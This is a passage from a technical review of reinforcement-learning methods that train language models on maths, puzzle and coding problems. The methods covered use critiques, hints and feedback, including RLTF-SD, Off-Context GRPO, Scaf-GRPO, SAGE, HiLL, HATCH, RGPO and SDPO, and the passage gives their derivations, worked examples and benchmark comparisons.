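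Exact weighting recovers the plain gradient, however small that gradient is. If the policy has almost no chance of solving a problem unaided, exact weighting gives almost no credit to the refinement that the critique made possible. These are mostly the problems where critiques are needed, so a method that learns quickly from critiques has to accept some bias.

### Long answers and extreme weights

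The weight of a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so small differences compound. If the token ratios are independent, with mean 1 and variance 0.01, the variance of their product is 1.01^T − 1 for an answer of T tokens. This variance is about 1.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000.

Song and colleagues measured the log ratio on AIME 2024 problems and found that it averaged 0.129 per token and 142 per answer. These are presumably values of log(Q/P), because log(P/Q) cannot have a positive average over refinements. A typical weight would then be e^−142, or roughly 10^−62. Nearly every refinement would contribute almost nothing to the estimate, which would be right on average only because of extremely rare answers with enormous weights.

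Trainers therefore usually weight each token by its own ratio and ignore the product. Song and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation that replaces W with 1 plus the sum of the log ratios. The approximation is accurate only when that sum is small, and here its magnitude is 142. On answers like these, token-level weighting optimises a different objective, with its own bias.

Suppose a critique leads the model to correct the token after "sin" to "²", and this token has probability 0.90 with the critique and 0.045 without it. The ratio is 0.05, so the strict correction, token-level weighting, shrinks the update for the corrected token to 0.05 of its unweighted size. GRPO's usual clipping doesn't raise this weight, because it leaves low ratios unchanged when the advantage is positive. CISPO, a variant that clips the weight itself and keeps the update, would raise it to 0.8 with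 ε = 0.2.

Song and colleagues drop the weights in their method, RLTF-SD. SD stands for self-distillation, because the policy with the critique teaches the policy without it. In their tests on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, both PPO-style and CISPO-style clipping made training unstable, and the unweighted version did better on both first and second answers. They present these comparisons as training curves and give no final scores.

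The other methods all use the plain problem as the prompt in the numerator of the ratio, since the goal is to improve the model's answers when it sees only the problem. They differ in the prompt they use in the denominator.

| Method | Prompt in the denominator | Weight on "²" | Weight on an equally rare token the critique didn't affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-GRPO | Problem | 0.21 | 0.21 |
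| GOLF | Problem, failed attempts and critiques | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| RLTF-SD | Problem | 1 | 1 |
| Off-Context GRPO | Problem and guidance | 0.05 | 1 |

The last two columns give the factor that multiplies each token's log-probability gradient at the first update when the advantage is positive. In the final column, the token has probability 0.045 under both prompts. Values can be compared only within a row, because the learning rate can offset differences in overall scale.

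RLTF-SD uses the same prompt in the numerator and denominator, so its ratio is 1. Critique-GRPO also leaves the critique out of its ratio, but adds a constant γ to the denominator to favour rare tokens (the table assumes γ = 0.1). This boosts rare tokens whether or not the critique influenced them. GOLF includes the pooled prompt in the denominator, as an importance correction would, but its policy shaping reverses the effect over much of the range, giving the most weight to tokens that the pooled prompt made about ten times more likely. Neither Critique-GRPO's ratio nor GOLF's gives an unbiased estimate for the plain problem.

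### Choosing the baseline

The trainer must also choose what to subtract from each refinement's reward. GRPO would normally subtract the mean reward of the refinements. With full importance weights, this is almost harmless because it only rescales the expected gradient.

Once critiques work well, improving them further makes the policy learn from them less often, even if it still fails most problems without a critique. If each refinement is right with probability 0.95, all eight are right in 0.95⁸ = 66% of groups, and those groups produce no update. At a success rate of 0.99, the share is 92%.

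RLTF-SD subtracts the mean reward of the first answers instead. The table compares the two choices, assuming the policy refines all eight attempts.

| First answers right | Refinements right | Second-answer baseline (right / wrong) | First-answer baseline (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | +0.625 / −0.375 | +1 / 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 / none | +0.75 / none |
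| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

With the first-answer baseline, a group of correct refinements stops teaching only when the policy no longer needs the critiques.

Song and colleagues also considered subtracting the first attempt's reward from the reward of its refinement. In the third row, this would give +1 to six refinements and 0 to the other two, whose first attempts were already right. They rejected this method because the model would learn nothing from those two and because it is usually noisier.

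They prove that the first-answer baseline adds no bias, but the proof relies on the importance weights that RLTF-SD drops. Without the weights, the baseline changes what the policy learns. If q is the success rate of refinements and b the baseline, the expected update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(R-b)\nabla\log P\big]=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(R-q)\nabla\log P\big]+(q-b)\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\nabla\log P\big]$$

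The first part favours right refinements over wrong ones. The second imitates all refinements, right or wrong, with a strength of q − b. Since b is the current success rate without help, the policy imitates its refinements in proportion to how much the critiques raised the success rate. This seems sensible and gives a reason to expect the method to work, but it does not guarantee that the method maximises plain-prompt reward.

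In the ablation, the first-answer baseline clearly beat the second-answer one. Both beat rejection sampling, which trains only on correct refinements. When every first answer is wrong, the first-answer baseline also trains only on correct refinements, as the first row of the table shows. So apart from differences in how strongly the two methods weight their losses, it must outperform rejection sampling because of problems that the policy already solves some of the time.

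### Results of RLTF-SD

The full method trains the policy with ordinary two-answer GRPO and adds the update on refinements as an auxiliary loss. GRPO trained on both answers is a close control because it uses the same critique model and also samples two answers per attempt. The table gives the better of the two GRPO runs for each benchmark. Language-model judges assigned the writing scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

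| Benchmark (training set) | Best GRPO run, first answer | RLTF-SD, first answer | RLTF-SD, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 83.0 | 89.2 |
| Binary Matrix | 95.0 | 97.6 | 98.9 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 52.6 | 54.8 | 72.5 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 57.8 | 59.8 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 5.8 | 8.8 | 18.5 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 5.0 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
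| LitBench (stories) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 9.20 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 6.29 | 6.71 | not reported |

Accuracy more than doubled on two of the puzzles. With 200 test puzzles per task, chance can't explain gaps of over 40 points. The maths gains are only about two points on MATH500 and at most one more problem solved on AIME, and there were no repeated runs to show how much they would vary.

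The second answers show how much the policy did not learn from the critiques. After training, a critique still adds 17 or 18 points on MATH500, but only six on Shortest Path. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test resembles the training data. A generator produces all the puzzles of one type from the same rules, so a procedure learned from one puzzle works on the next, whereas a correction to one competition problem may not help much with another.

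The writing results are harder to interpret. Feedback Descent uses written feedback to rewrite the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It scored 8.25 on LitBench, well above either GRPO run, but much of that gain may come from better instructions about what the judge likes. On WritingBench, it scored 5.30, below the untrained model's 5.71, while RLTF-SD kept an advantage.

Song and colleagues also replaced the critiques with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. RLTF-SD then did worse on both tasks they tried, Knights and Knaves and MATH500. For two-answer GRPO on Knights and Knaves, the change made little difference to the first answer. The content of a critique had little effect there until the policy trained on the refinement as an answer to the plain problem. (Their other method, RLTF-FM, instead trains the policy to predict the critique.)

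### Off-Context GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues keep the importance weights. They usually give the model the beginning of a reference solution instead of a critique, but the mismatch is the same. They collected 595 problems from the MATH training set that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. For each one, they revealed the first 20% of the solution, then 40%, and so on, until at least one of eight answers was right. They then trained the policy on both the plain and the guided version of each problem. For guided answers, each token's importance weight is its probability given the plain problem divided by its probability given the guided prompt.

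They interpret the weights as a way of assigning credit. If guidance raises the success rate from p to q, the average weight is p/q for correct answers and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for wrong ones, as in the cos 2θ example. A correct answer that leans heavily on the guidance earns little, and a failure despite the guidance costs more. (For a correct answer, the log of the inverse weight is what Xia and colleagues call hint reliance.)

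The proof that this correction is unbiased applies to the weight of a whole answer. It doesn't cover the training runs, which use clipped ratios for single tokens. Using token-level ratios may help in practice. On a problem with 64 straight failures, exact whole-answer weights would leave almost nothing to learn from, while token-level weights reduce the influence of only the tokens that depend on the guidance and leave the rest of a correct answer at nearly full weight.

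A second theorem limits the variance of a single token's weight to e^(2nη) − 1, where n is the number of guidance tokens and η is the most that any one of them can shift the log probability of the next answer token. With η = 0.05, the limit is 1.7 for ten guidance tokens and 147 for fifty, hence the advice to use the shortest guidance that works. Agrawal and colleagues stress that the limit doesn't depend on the length of the answer. The weight of a whole answer still depends on its length, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the extreme values that Song and colleagues measured.

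Without the weights, Agrawal and colleagues saw gradients spike and the reward collapse, whereas Song and colleagues got their best results. One plausible reason for the difference is how the methods treat wrong answers. With GRPO's usual baseline, wrong guided answers get negative advantages, and an update can keep lowering the probability of a token that is already improbable. RLTF-SD's baseline is near 0 on hard problems, so it barely penalises wrong refinements. The kind of help may matter too, since a refinement revises the policy's own attempt, whereas a guided answer continues someone else's solution. Neither paper tests these explanations separately.

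POPE, the strongest of the earlier methods that Agrawal and colleagues reimplemented, trains with the guidance in both parts of the ratio. Scores are the percentage of single attempts that are correct, and the main results are averages over three seeds.

| Method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 1983–2026 | Gaokao 2023 | OmniMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17.5 | 44.0 | 22.0 | 27.8 |
| POPE | 18.7 | 48.9 | 23.2 | 30.3 |
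| Off-Context GRPO | 19.1 | 51.6 | 24.3 | 31.7 |

About two thirds of Off-Context GRPO's 3.9-point gain over GRPO comes from Gaokao, a set of Chinese university entrance questions on which GRPO's score had a standard deviation of 3.2 points between seeds. GRPO also had less training, because all runs lasted four epochs and adding guided versions of the problems roughly doubled the number of prompts in each epoch. POPE used the same enlarged data, so Off-Context GRPO's 1.4-point lead over POPE is a better estimate of what the correction contributes. Even that lead is uncertain, because there were only three seeds and the standard deviations on Gaokao were above two points.

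Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the correction matters more for smaller models. Two of the earlier methods did fall below GRPO at 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, but POPE did not. Off-Context GRPO led POPE by 1.2 points at 3 billion and 1.5 points at 1.5 billion, about the same as at 7 billion. The runs at the two smaller sizes used one seed each.

In a separate experiment, the policy got written hints instead of partial solutions, with more detailed hints if it kept failing. Single-attempt accuracy on the 595 hard training problems was 1.4%, compared with 0.7% for GRPO, a relative gain of 91.3%. That is about eight correct answers instead of four when the policy tries every problem once. The standard deviation was 0.2 points for both methods, so the gain is probably real, but it is large in relative terms mostly because GRPO's accuracy was close to zero. Over the five test benchmarks,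 the average gain was 1.4 points. A version that chose each problem's hint before training reached 2.7% on the same training problems, a relative gain of 277%, but its average on the test benchmarks was slightly below GRPO's.

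## What changes when help comes as a hint before the attempt?

RLTF-SD and Off-Context GRPO both train the policy on answers it wrote with a different prompt. A trainer can avoid this mismatch by keeping the help in the prompt during the update. When every answer in a group is wrong, the trainer adds a hint to the problem, the policy writes a new group of answers to the hinted prompt, and GRPO compares those answers with one another as usual. The numerator and denominator of the importance ratio both use the hinted prompt, so every ratio starts at 1.

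In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared computing the loss with and without the hint in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,500 very hard maths problems, always sampling answers with a hint. The model averaged 59.2% on six benchmarks when the loss included the hint and 56.5% when it used only the plain problem.

Training with a hint in the prompt makes a correct answer more likely given both the problem and the hint, but the deployed model will see only the problem. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) tested models trained with QuestA, which puts the first half of the reference solution in the prompt. They gave the models eight attempts at each training problem, with and without the half-solution. Removing it lowered the share of problems solved at least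 once by 27.3% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10.8% for a 4-billion-parameter one. They conclude that the models had come to rely on the hint. That may be right, but half a solution would help almost any model, so the test also needs the same comparison for a model trained without hints.

### Fixed hints in three grades

Scaf-GRPO, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaf-GRPO*, gives the policy as little help as it can. For the first 15% of training there are no hints, because the policy will learn to solve many of the problems it fails at first by itself. After that, an all-wrong group triggers a search through three grades of hint, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote in advance from the reference solution. For the problem of finding cos 2θ from sin θ = 3/5, they might look like this:

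| Grade | Possible hint |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Use a double-angle identity for cosine. |
| Planning | Write cos 2θ in terms of sin θ alone, then substitute the given value. |
| Solution | cos 2θ = 1 − 2 sin²θ, and sin²θ = 9/25. |

The trainer reveals each grade of hint piece by piece and stops at the first correct answer, which replaces a randomly chosen failure in the original group. With eight rollouts, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven remaining failures get −0.38 each. The correct answer is trained with the hint in its prompt and the failures with the plain problem, so the only direct effect on the plain problem is to make seven wrong answers less likely. Liao and colleagues object that mixing two prompts in one group makes the baseline's meaning unclear. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried using the plain problem in the numerator of the importance ratio and the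 hinted prompt in the denominator, as Off-Context GRPO does, but report that this made training unstable.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Scaf-GRPO averaged 50.9% over seven maths benchmarks, compared with 45.2% for GRPO. Three quarters of that gain comes from two AIME sets and one AMC set, where Scaf-GRPO solved ten more of the 100 problems than GRPO, with one attempt at each. The gains on four other models were between 2.7 and 3.9 points.

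Giving less help worked better in the ablations. The average fell to 48.4% when the policy went straight to the most concrete grade of hint, to 47.7% when it received each hint whole, and to about 46% when hints were available from the first step.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also counted "graduations", problems that the policy first solved with a hint and later solved without one. There were 2,670 on the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model and 483 on the 7-billion one, which shows that the policy can still solve some problems after the hint is removed. The comparison with GRPO (1,123 and 434) is less informative because the GRPO figures count a different event, a move from total failure to success. The comparison also doesn't match the benchmark results, since the 7-billion model had the smallest relative increase in graduations and the largest gain in accuracy.

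Liao and colleagues did not reproduce Scaf-GRPO's gain over GRPO when they reran it on 15,000 problems with hints from GPT-5.2. It scored 0.1 to 0.4 points below GRPO on maths for all three models they tried. Their training set included easy problems, which the original work had filtered out, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because Scaf-GRPO beat GRPO by more than four points on unfiltered data too in the original tests.

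### Hints the policy writes for itself

In SAGE, Liao and colleagues' own method, the policy writes its own hints. During training, it turns the reference solution into a short plan of the procedure. If all eight rollouts on the plain problem fail, the policy tries again with a weak hint, then stronger ones, up to three levels, and stops at the first level that yields a correct answer. All the answers in the final group share one prompt, and the loss includes the hint.

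The argument for writing new hints throughout training is that mixed groups are most common when the policy succeeds half the time. A hint that raises the success rate from 0.02 to 0.5 increases the share of mixed groups of eight from 15% to 99%, but one that raises it to 0.98 brings the share back down to 15%. The best hint is therefore one with which the policy succeeds about half the time, and a hint that achieves this early in training will give too much help later on.

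The experimental results are consistent with this. On the 4,500 hard problems, rotating through ten fixed hints per problem scored 0.9 points higher than using a single fixed hint, and writing fresh hints added another 2.0 points.

In the main experiments, SAGE beat GRPO by 2.0 points on Llama-3.2-3B, 1.2 on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 on Qwen3-4B. On Llama, it reduced the share of training problems that never produced a correct answer from 40.2% to 30.0%. On Qwen3-4B, the share fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%, so newly solved problems can hardly explain the gain there. Extra computation might explain it, because SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO to train on Qwen2.5-7B and there was no GRPO run of matching length. A faster version, which chooses the hint level from the previous epoch's success rate, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and kept between 0.2 and 1.1 points of the gain.

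### HiLL: a second model learns to write hints

In HiLL (hint learning), by Xia and colleagues, a second model reads a failed attempt before it writes the hint, whereas SAGE's hints don't depend on what the policy got wrong. The hint writer starts as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, learns from how well its hints work, and is used only during training.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the hint writer receives the problem, one of the wrong answers chosen at random, and the reference solution. It writes four candidates, each with an analysis of the failure followed by a hint of one to three sentences. HiLL rejects a hint that has the wrong format, makes the prompt too long, or gives away the final answer or a key intermediate computation. The policy then writes eight answers for each remaining hint, or up to 32 extra answers per problem.

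A rejected hint gets a reward of −0.2. For any other hint, the reward is

$$R=\big[1-\hat p_h^{\,G}-(1-\hat p_h)^G\big]\cdot\exp\!\big(-\max(\hat\rho,0)/T\big)$$

where p̂_h is the success rate with the hint, G is the group size, ρ̂ measures hint reliance and T is 0.3. The first factor is the probability of a mixed group, so a useless hint and one that makes every answer correct both earn nothing. The second factor lowers the reward when correct answers depend on the hint. To measure this, HiLL computes the log probability of each correct answer with and without the hint, divides the difference by the number of tokens, and averages over the correct answers.

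Here are four possible hints for the cos 2θ problem, with invented success rates and reliances:

| Hint | Correct out of eight | Reliance per token | First factor | Second factor | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test your identity on an angle whose cosine you know. | 1 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.56 | +1.06 |
| The identity is cos 2θ = 1 − 2 sin²θ. | 3 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.50 | +0.89 |
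| Draw the angle first. | 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 | −0.66 |
| The answer is 7/25. | rejected | none | none | none | −0.20 | −1.28 |

The first hint is selected, although the second led to three times as many correct answers. The eight answers generated with the first hint replace the original group, and the policy trains on them with GRPO, with the hint still in the prompt. The hint writer also trains with GRPO, using the four hints as a group and the advantages in the last column. As the policy improves, it can solve some problems without the hints it previously required, and the hint writer trains on the remaining failures.

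### What hint reliance can guarantee

The penalty on hint reliance comes from a bound on the policy's success rate without the hint. Let P(y) be the probability of answer y given the plain problem and P_h(y) its probability given the problem with the hint, and let p and p_h be the corresponding success rates. The hint reliance of an answer is log P_h(y) − log P(y), and ρ is its average over correct hinted answers.

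The probability of a correct answer is the success rate times the probability of that particular answer among the correct ones. Applying this to both prompts gives

$$\log\frac{P_h(y)}{P(y)}=\log\frac{p_h}{p}+\log\frac{P_h(y\mid\text{correct})}{P(y\mid\text{correct})}$$

Averaging over correct hinted answers turns the left side into ρ and the last term into a KL divergence:

$$\rho=\log\frac{p_h}{p}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_h(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)$$

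A KL divergence is never negative, so ρ ≥ log(p_h/p), which rearranges to

$$p\ \ge\ p_h\,e^{-\rho}$$

If the policy succeeds half the time with the hint, the bound guarantees an unaided success rate of at least 0.068 when ρ = 2, but only 0.00002 when ρ = 10.

Both success rates are those of the policy before the update. The bound therefore describes what the policy can already do without the hint, and it doesn't predict how much training on the hinted answers will improve that. A low ρ may even mean that the hint contributed little, because a hint with zero reliance doesn't raise the success rate. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.02 to 0.5, ρ must be at least log 25, or about 3.2.

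The reward also uses reliance per token, while the bound depends on the total over the whole answer. The best hint in the table has a reliance of 0.05 per token, which adds up to 25 over a 500-token answer. With p_h = 1/8, the bound then guarantees a success rate of only about 2 × 10⁻¹², while the same reliance reduces the reward by just 15%. The penalty therefore has to be justified by experiments rather than by the bound.

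### HiLL's results

The table shows average accuracy, without hints, on six maths benchmarks and on two benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Xia and colleagues took the scores for the earlier methods from Liao and colleagues, who used the same 15,000 training problems.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, maths | Llama-3.2-3B, other | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
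| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

HiLL beats GRPO by about three points on maths, and the penalty accounts for a third of that gain on Llama and nearly half on Qwen. Without the penalty, HiLL does about as well as SAGE, even though its hint writer is much better at maths than either policy. (Untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 65.8% on the same six benchmarks in tests by Liao and colleagues.) No run kept the hint writer fixed, so these results don't show whether training it helped. HiLL also took 3.8 times as long per step as GRPO on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen, and there was no GRPO run with the same total training time.

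Reliance rose steadily during training without the penalty and stayed low with it. Lower values of T, which penalise reliance more heavily, made correct answers less dependent on the hint but turned fewer all-wrong groups into mixed ones. All three values of T that Xia and colleagues tried gave better accuracy than no penalty. Introducing the hint with "Here is a hint to help you" raised reliance, because the policy then began answers with phrases like "Given the hint", which are improbable when there is no hint.

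The penalty also made hints shorter and less mathematical. For a problem about the path of a moving intersection point, HiLL's hint was to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. Without the penalty, the hint was 108 words long and set up the coordinates and the equations of the lines. The policy got one answer in eight right with the short hint and three in eight with the long one.

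Another example shows that neither the leak check nor the penalty reliably keeps answers out of hints. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. HiLL's hint describes the result as "just above 25", and the cosine rule gives exactly 25. The hint writer's instructions forbid specific numerical values, but this hint passed the leak check, and Xia and colleagues present it as conceptual guidance. Only one answer in eight was correct with the hint, so the policy made little use of the number.

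### Withdrawing hints during training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Learn*, argue that hints should lose influence as the policy improves. In their experiments on Qwen3-8B, the updates from hinted and unhinted problems were often nearly perpendicular, so progress on one did little for the other. With several hints per failed problem, unaided accuracy rose faster at first but later declined. With one hint, it rose more slowly and kept rising.

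Their method, HATCH, uses a single model as both policy and hint writer. It writes four hints for each problem with an all-wrong group and trains on all four groups of hinted answers, multiplying their advantages by a weight

$$\beta=\operatorname{clip}(\kappa\,x^{\gamma},\,0,\,1),\qquad x=\frac{\text{share of all-wrong groups}}{\text{share of all-wrong groups}+\text{share of mixed groups}}$$

Both shares are running averages over plain problems, κ sets the overall strength, and γ = 5 worked best. With κ = 1, if 60% of groups are all wrong and 20% are mixed, x is 0.75 and the weight is 0.24. Once 20% are all wrong and 40% are mixed, the weight falls to 0.004.

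HATCH trains hint writing with its own loss, based on how much each hint improves accuracy and how much correct answers rely on it. When the gradient of this loss opposes the gradient for solving problems, HATCH removes the opposing part.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.39 | 36.43 | 47.58 |
| QuestA | 6.07 | 37.01 | 49.07 |
| HiLL | 5.74 | 37.15 | 49.44 |
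| HATCH | 7.09 | 39.99 | 53.76 |

These are average accuracies on nine maths benchmarks, measured without hints over three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points. HATCH leads clearly on the two Qwen models. HiLL beats GRPO by 0.4 to 1.9 points here, a smaller gain than in its own paper.

The ablations on Qwen3-8B show how much the withdrawal matters. With a fixed weight on hinted answers, accuracy was 44.96%, lower than GRPO without hints. Lowering the weight on a preset linear schedule gave 48.25%, and a staged exponential one gave 51.25%. The fixed-weight result shows that more signal from hinted problems can make the policy worse at problems without hints. It doesn't mean that every method that keeps its hints does badly, since HATCH can train on 32 hinted answers per failed problem and HiLL trains on eight.

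Wang and colleagues also ran a test that HiLL lacked. When the policy wrote fresh hints but didn't train on writing them, accuracy fell from 53.76% to 50.16%. Fixed hints from a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave 48.80%. Learning to write hints seems to have helped, and fresh hints from the policy worked better than fixed ones from a stronger model.

### Keeping only answers that beat every unaided attempt

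*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) goes back to training on the plain problem. The policy first attempts each problem without help. If it has failed the problem in earlier epochs, it then writes a second set of answers from a prompt that includes the opening of the reference solution, a previous attempt and that attempt's score. RGPO accepts a guided answer only if its reward is higher than that of every unaided attempt. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then makes the accepted answer more likely given the plain problem, alongside the usual GRPO update on the unaided attempts.

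The hint grows by one segment after an epoch in which every unaided attempt fails and shrinks by one if any unaided attempt succeeds. With four unaided attempts per problem, it tends to shrink once the unaided success rate passes about 16%. Splitting the samples between unaided and hinted attempts makes a correct answer much easier to find. If the policy succeeds 2% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a hint, four attempts of each kind produce at least one success 94% of the time, compared with 15% for eight unaided attempts.

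Phan and colleagues tested the acceptance rule in a simulation where the reference solutions were wrong about three of eight difficult kinds of step. On hard problems, GRPO scored 0.0% and RGPO 99.5%. Direct imitation of the references reached 12.8%, and RGPO without the acceptance rule did about the same because it also learned the errors. A model trained with the full reference in its prompt fell to chance when the reference was removed. RGPO accepted only 7.4 guided answers per run on average. These were enough because the same eight kinds of step recurred, which may not happen in real mathematics.

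On Qwen2.5-3B, RGPO averaged 26.8% over four maths benchmarks, compared with 21.8% for HINT, the best earlier method, and 19.7% for GRPO. Over 40% of the lead over HINT comes from Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems. RGPO scored 22.1% there, while GRPO and the six other methods all scored between 12.2% and 13.4%. A gap that large on one benchmark could partly reflect differences in how the models were trained or scored.

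It is also unclear how much the hint contributes to an accepted answer. In one published example, the policy has to count the ways to settle planets with 12 units of colonists, given five Earth-like planets that need two units each and six Mars-like planets that need one each. The first attempt sets up the right equation but counts one way to choose eight Mars-like planets from six, which adds ten impossible combinations and gives a total of 110. RGPO cuts reference solutions by character count, so the hint breaks off mid-word, after restating how many units each kind of planet needs, which the first attempt had already used. The guided answer stays within the limit of six Mars-like planets and gets the correct total, 100. Seeing the failed attempt and its score, or just having another try, could have been enough to fix the error.

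## Can a critique teach without a refinement?

To learn from refinements or hinted attempts, the policy has to write a whole new answer, and it usually learns little unless that answer is right. A critique can also train the policy without a new answer. The policy can learn to predict the critique of its attempt, or the trainer can use the critique to re-score the tokens already in the attempt.

### Predicting the critique

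Song and colleagues, who devised RLTF-SD, call their prediction method RLTF-FM, for feedback modelling. After an attempt y at a problem x, a prompt asks the policy for a critique. The loss measures how improbable the policy finds the critique c that a larger model wrote:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{FM}}=-\sum_k \log P(c_k\mid x,\,y,\,c_{<k})$$

The policy then maximises the two-answer GRPO objective minus λ times this loss, where λ sets the strength of the prediction task.

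Suppose the policy leaves the sine unsquared in the cos 2θ problem, and the critique says that the sine "must be squared". If the policy gives "squared" a probability of 0.10 at that point, the token adds −log 0.10 = 2.30 to the loss, and the update makes the token more likely there. This happens even when every attempt in the group is wrong. But the loss treats the attempt as fixed text, so the update doesn't directly train the policy to square the sine in its answers. Any improvement in the answers has to come through the weights that answering and critiquing share.

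Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that learning to predict critiques helps. If 2% of rollouts succeed, estimating even one component of the reward gradient takes on the order of 50 rollouts (1/0.02). The successful rollouts may also change the model's internal representation in only a few directions, and varied critiques can supply others. The proofs assume a fixed set of rollouts and a much simplified model, so they show how prediction could help but don't establish that it does in a large language model.

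The table gives first-answer scores, as marks out of 10 for the two writing benchmarks and as percentages for the others. Two-answer GRPO is the natural control because RLTF-FM adds only the prediction loss to it.

| Benchmark (training set) | Two-answer GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
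| MATH500 (DAPO) | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

RLTF-FM did better than RLTF-SD on the puzzles and MATH500, and worse on writing. Its lead on MATH500 may come partly from training the policy to reproduce a much larger model's critiques word for word, including any correct mathematics they contain. RLTF-SD passes on only what the policy uses in its own refinement. Song and colleagues did not repeat their verdict-only test with RLTF-FM, so it's unclear how much of its gain depends on criticism of the policy's own mistakes.

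A policy trained this way can also critique its own answers after deployment. Song and colleagues let it answer, critique and revise for up to five rounds on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. On maths, rewarding self-critiques that led to correct second answers improved revision no more than ordinary GRPO did. Adding the prediction loss made revision clearly more effective, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

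### Re-scoring the failed attempt

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced, uses the policy as its own teacher. After an attempt, the same model gets the problem and the feedback f in its prompt. It writes nothing new. At each position in the attempt, it computes the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and the policy trains towards them:

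$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SDPO}}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\ \|\ P(\cdot\mid x,\,f,\,y_{<t})\big)$$

Training holds the second distribution fixed, so that the policy moves towards the teacher and not the reverse. The gradient has the form of a policy gradient in which each possible next token v has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{P(v\mid x,\,f,\,y_{<t})}{P(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

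Suppose the policy has to write a function that averages a list and returns 0 for an empty one. It writes:

```
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The test program reports "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero" and gives the last input as an empty list. With invented probabilities, the re-scoring might look like this:

| Position | Possible next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
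|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of second line | return (written) | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| Start of second line | if | 0.06 | 0.65 | +2.38 |
| After "/" | len (written) | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| After "len(xs)" | end of program (written) | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.87 |
| After "len(xs)" | if | 0.02 | 0.50 | +3.22 |

The error message makes "if" more likely at the start of the second line, where the program could check for an empty list before dividing. The program could also check at the end of the line, because Python allows the line to continue with "if xs else 0". The probability of "len" hardly changes, since it is still the natural way to finish the division. If all other tokens at the start of the line have a total probability of 0.04 without the error message and 0.05 with it, that position adds 0.90 × 1.10 − 0.06 × 2.38 − 0.04 × 0.22 ≈ 0.84 to the loss. The update raises the probability of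 "if" even though the policy never wrote it, whereas GRPO would treat every token in the program alike.

SDPO compares the 100 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest together, using a symmetric version of the KL divergence. Its teacher changes more slowly than the policy, because training became unstable when the teacher was always the current policy.

### Results on coding problems

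Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO and 27.9% before training. But the teacher often saw more than error messages. If another rollout in the group had passed the tests, its program also went into the prompt. Separate runs of 60 steps show what each kind of feedback contributed:

| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's own answers before training | Policy after training |
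|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Correct program from the group | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

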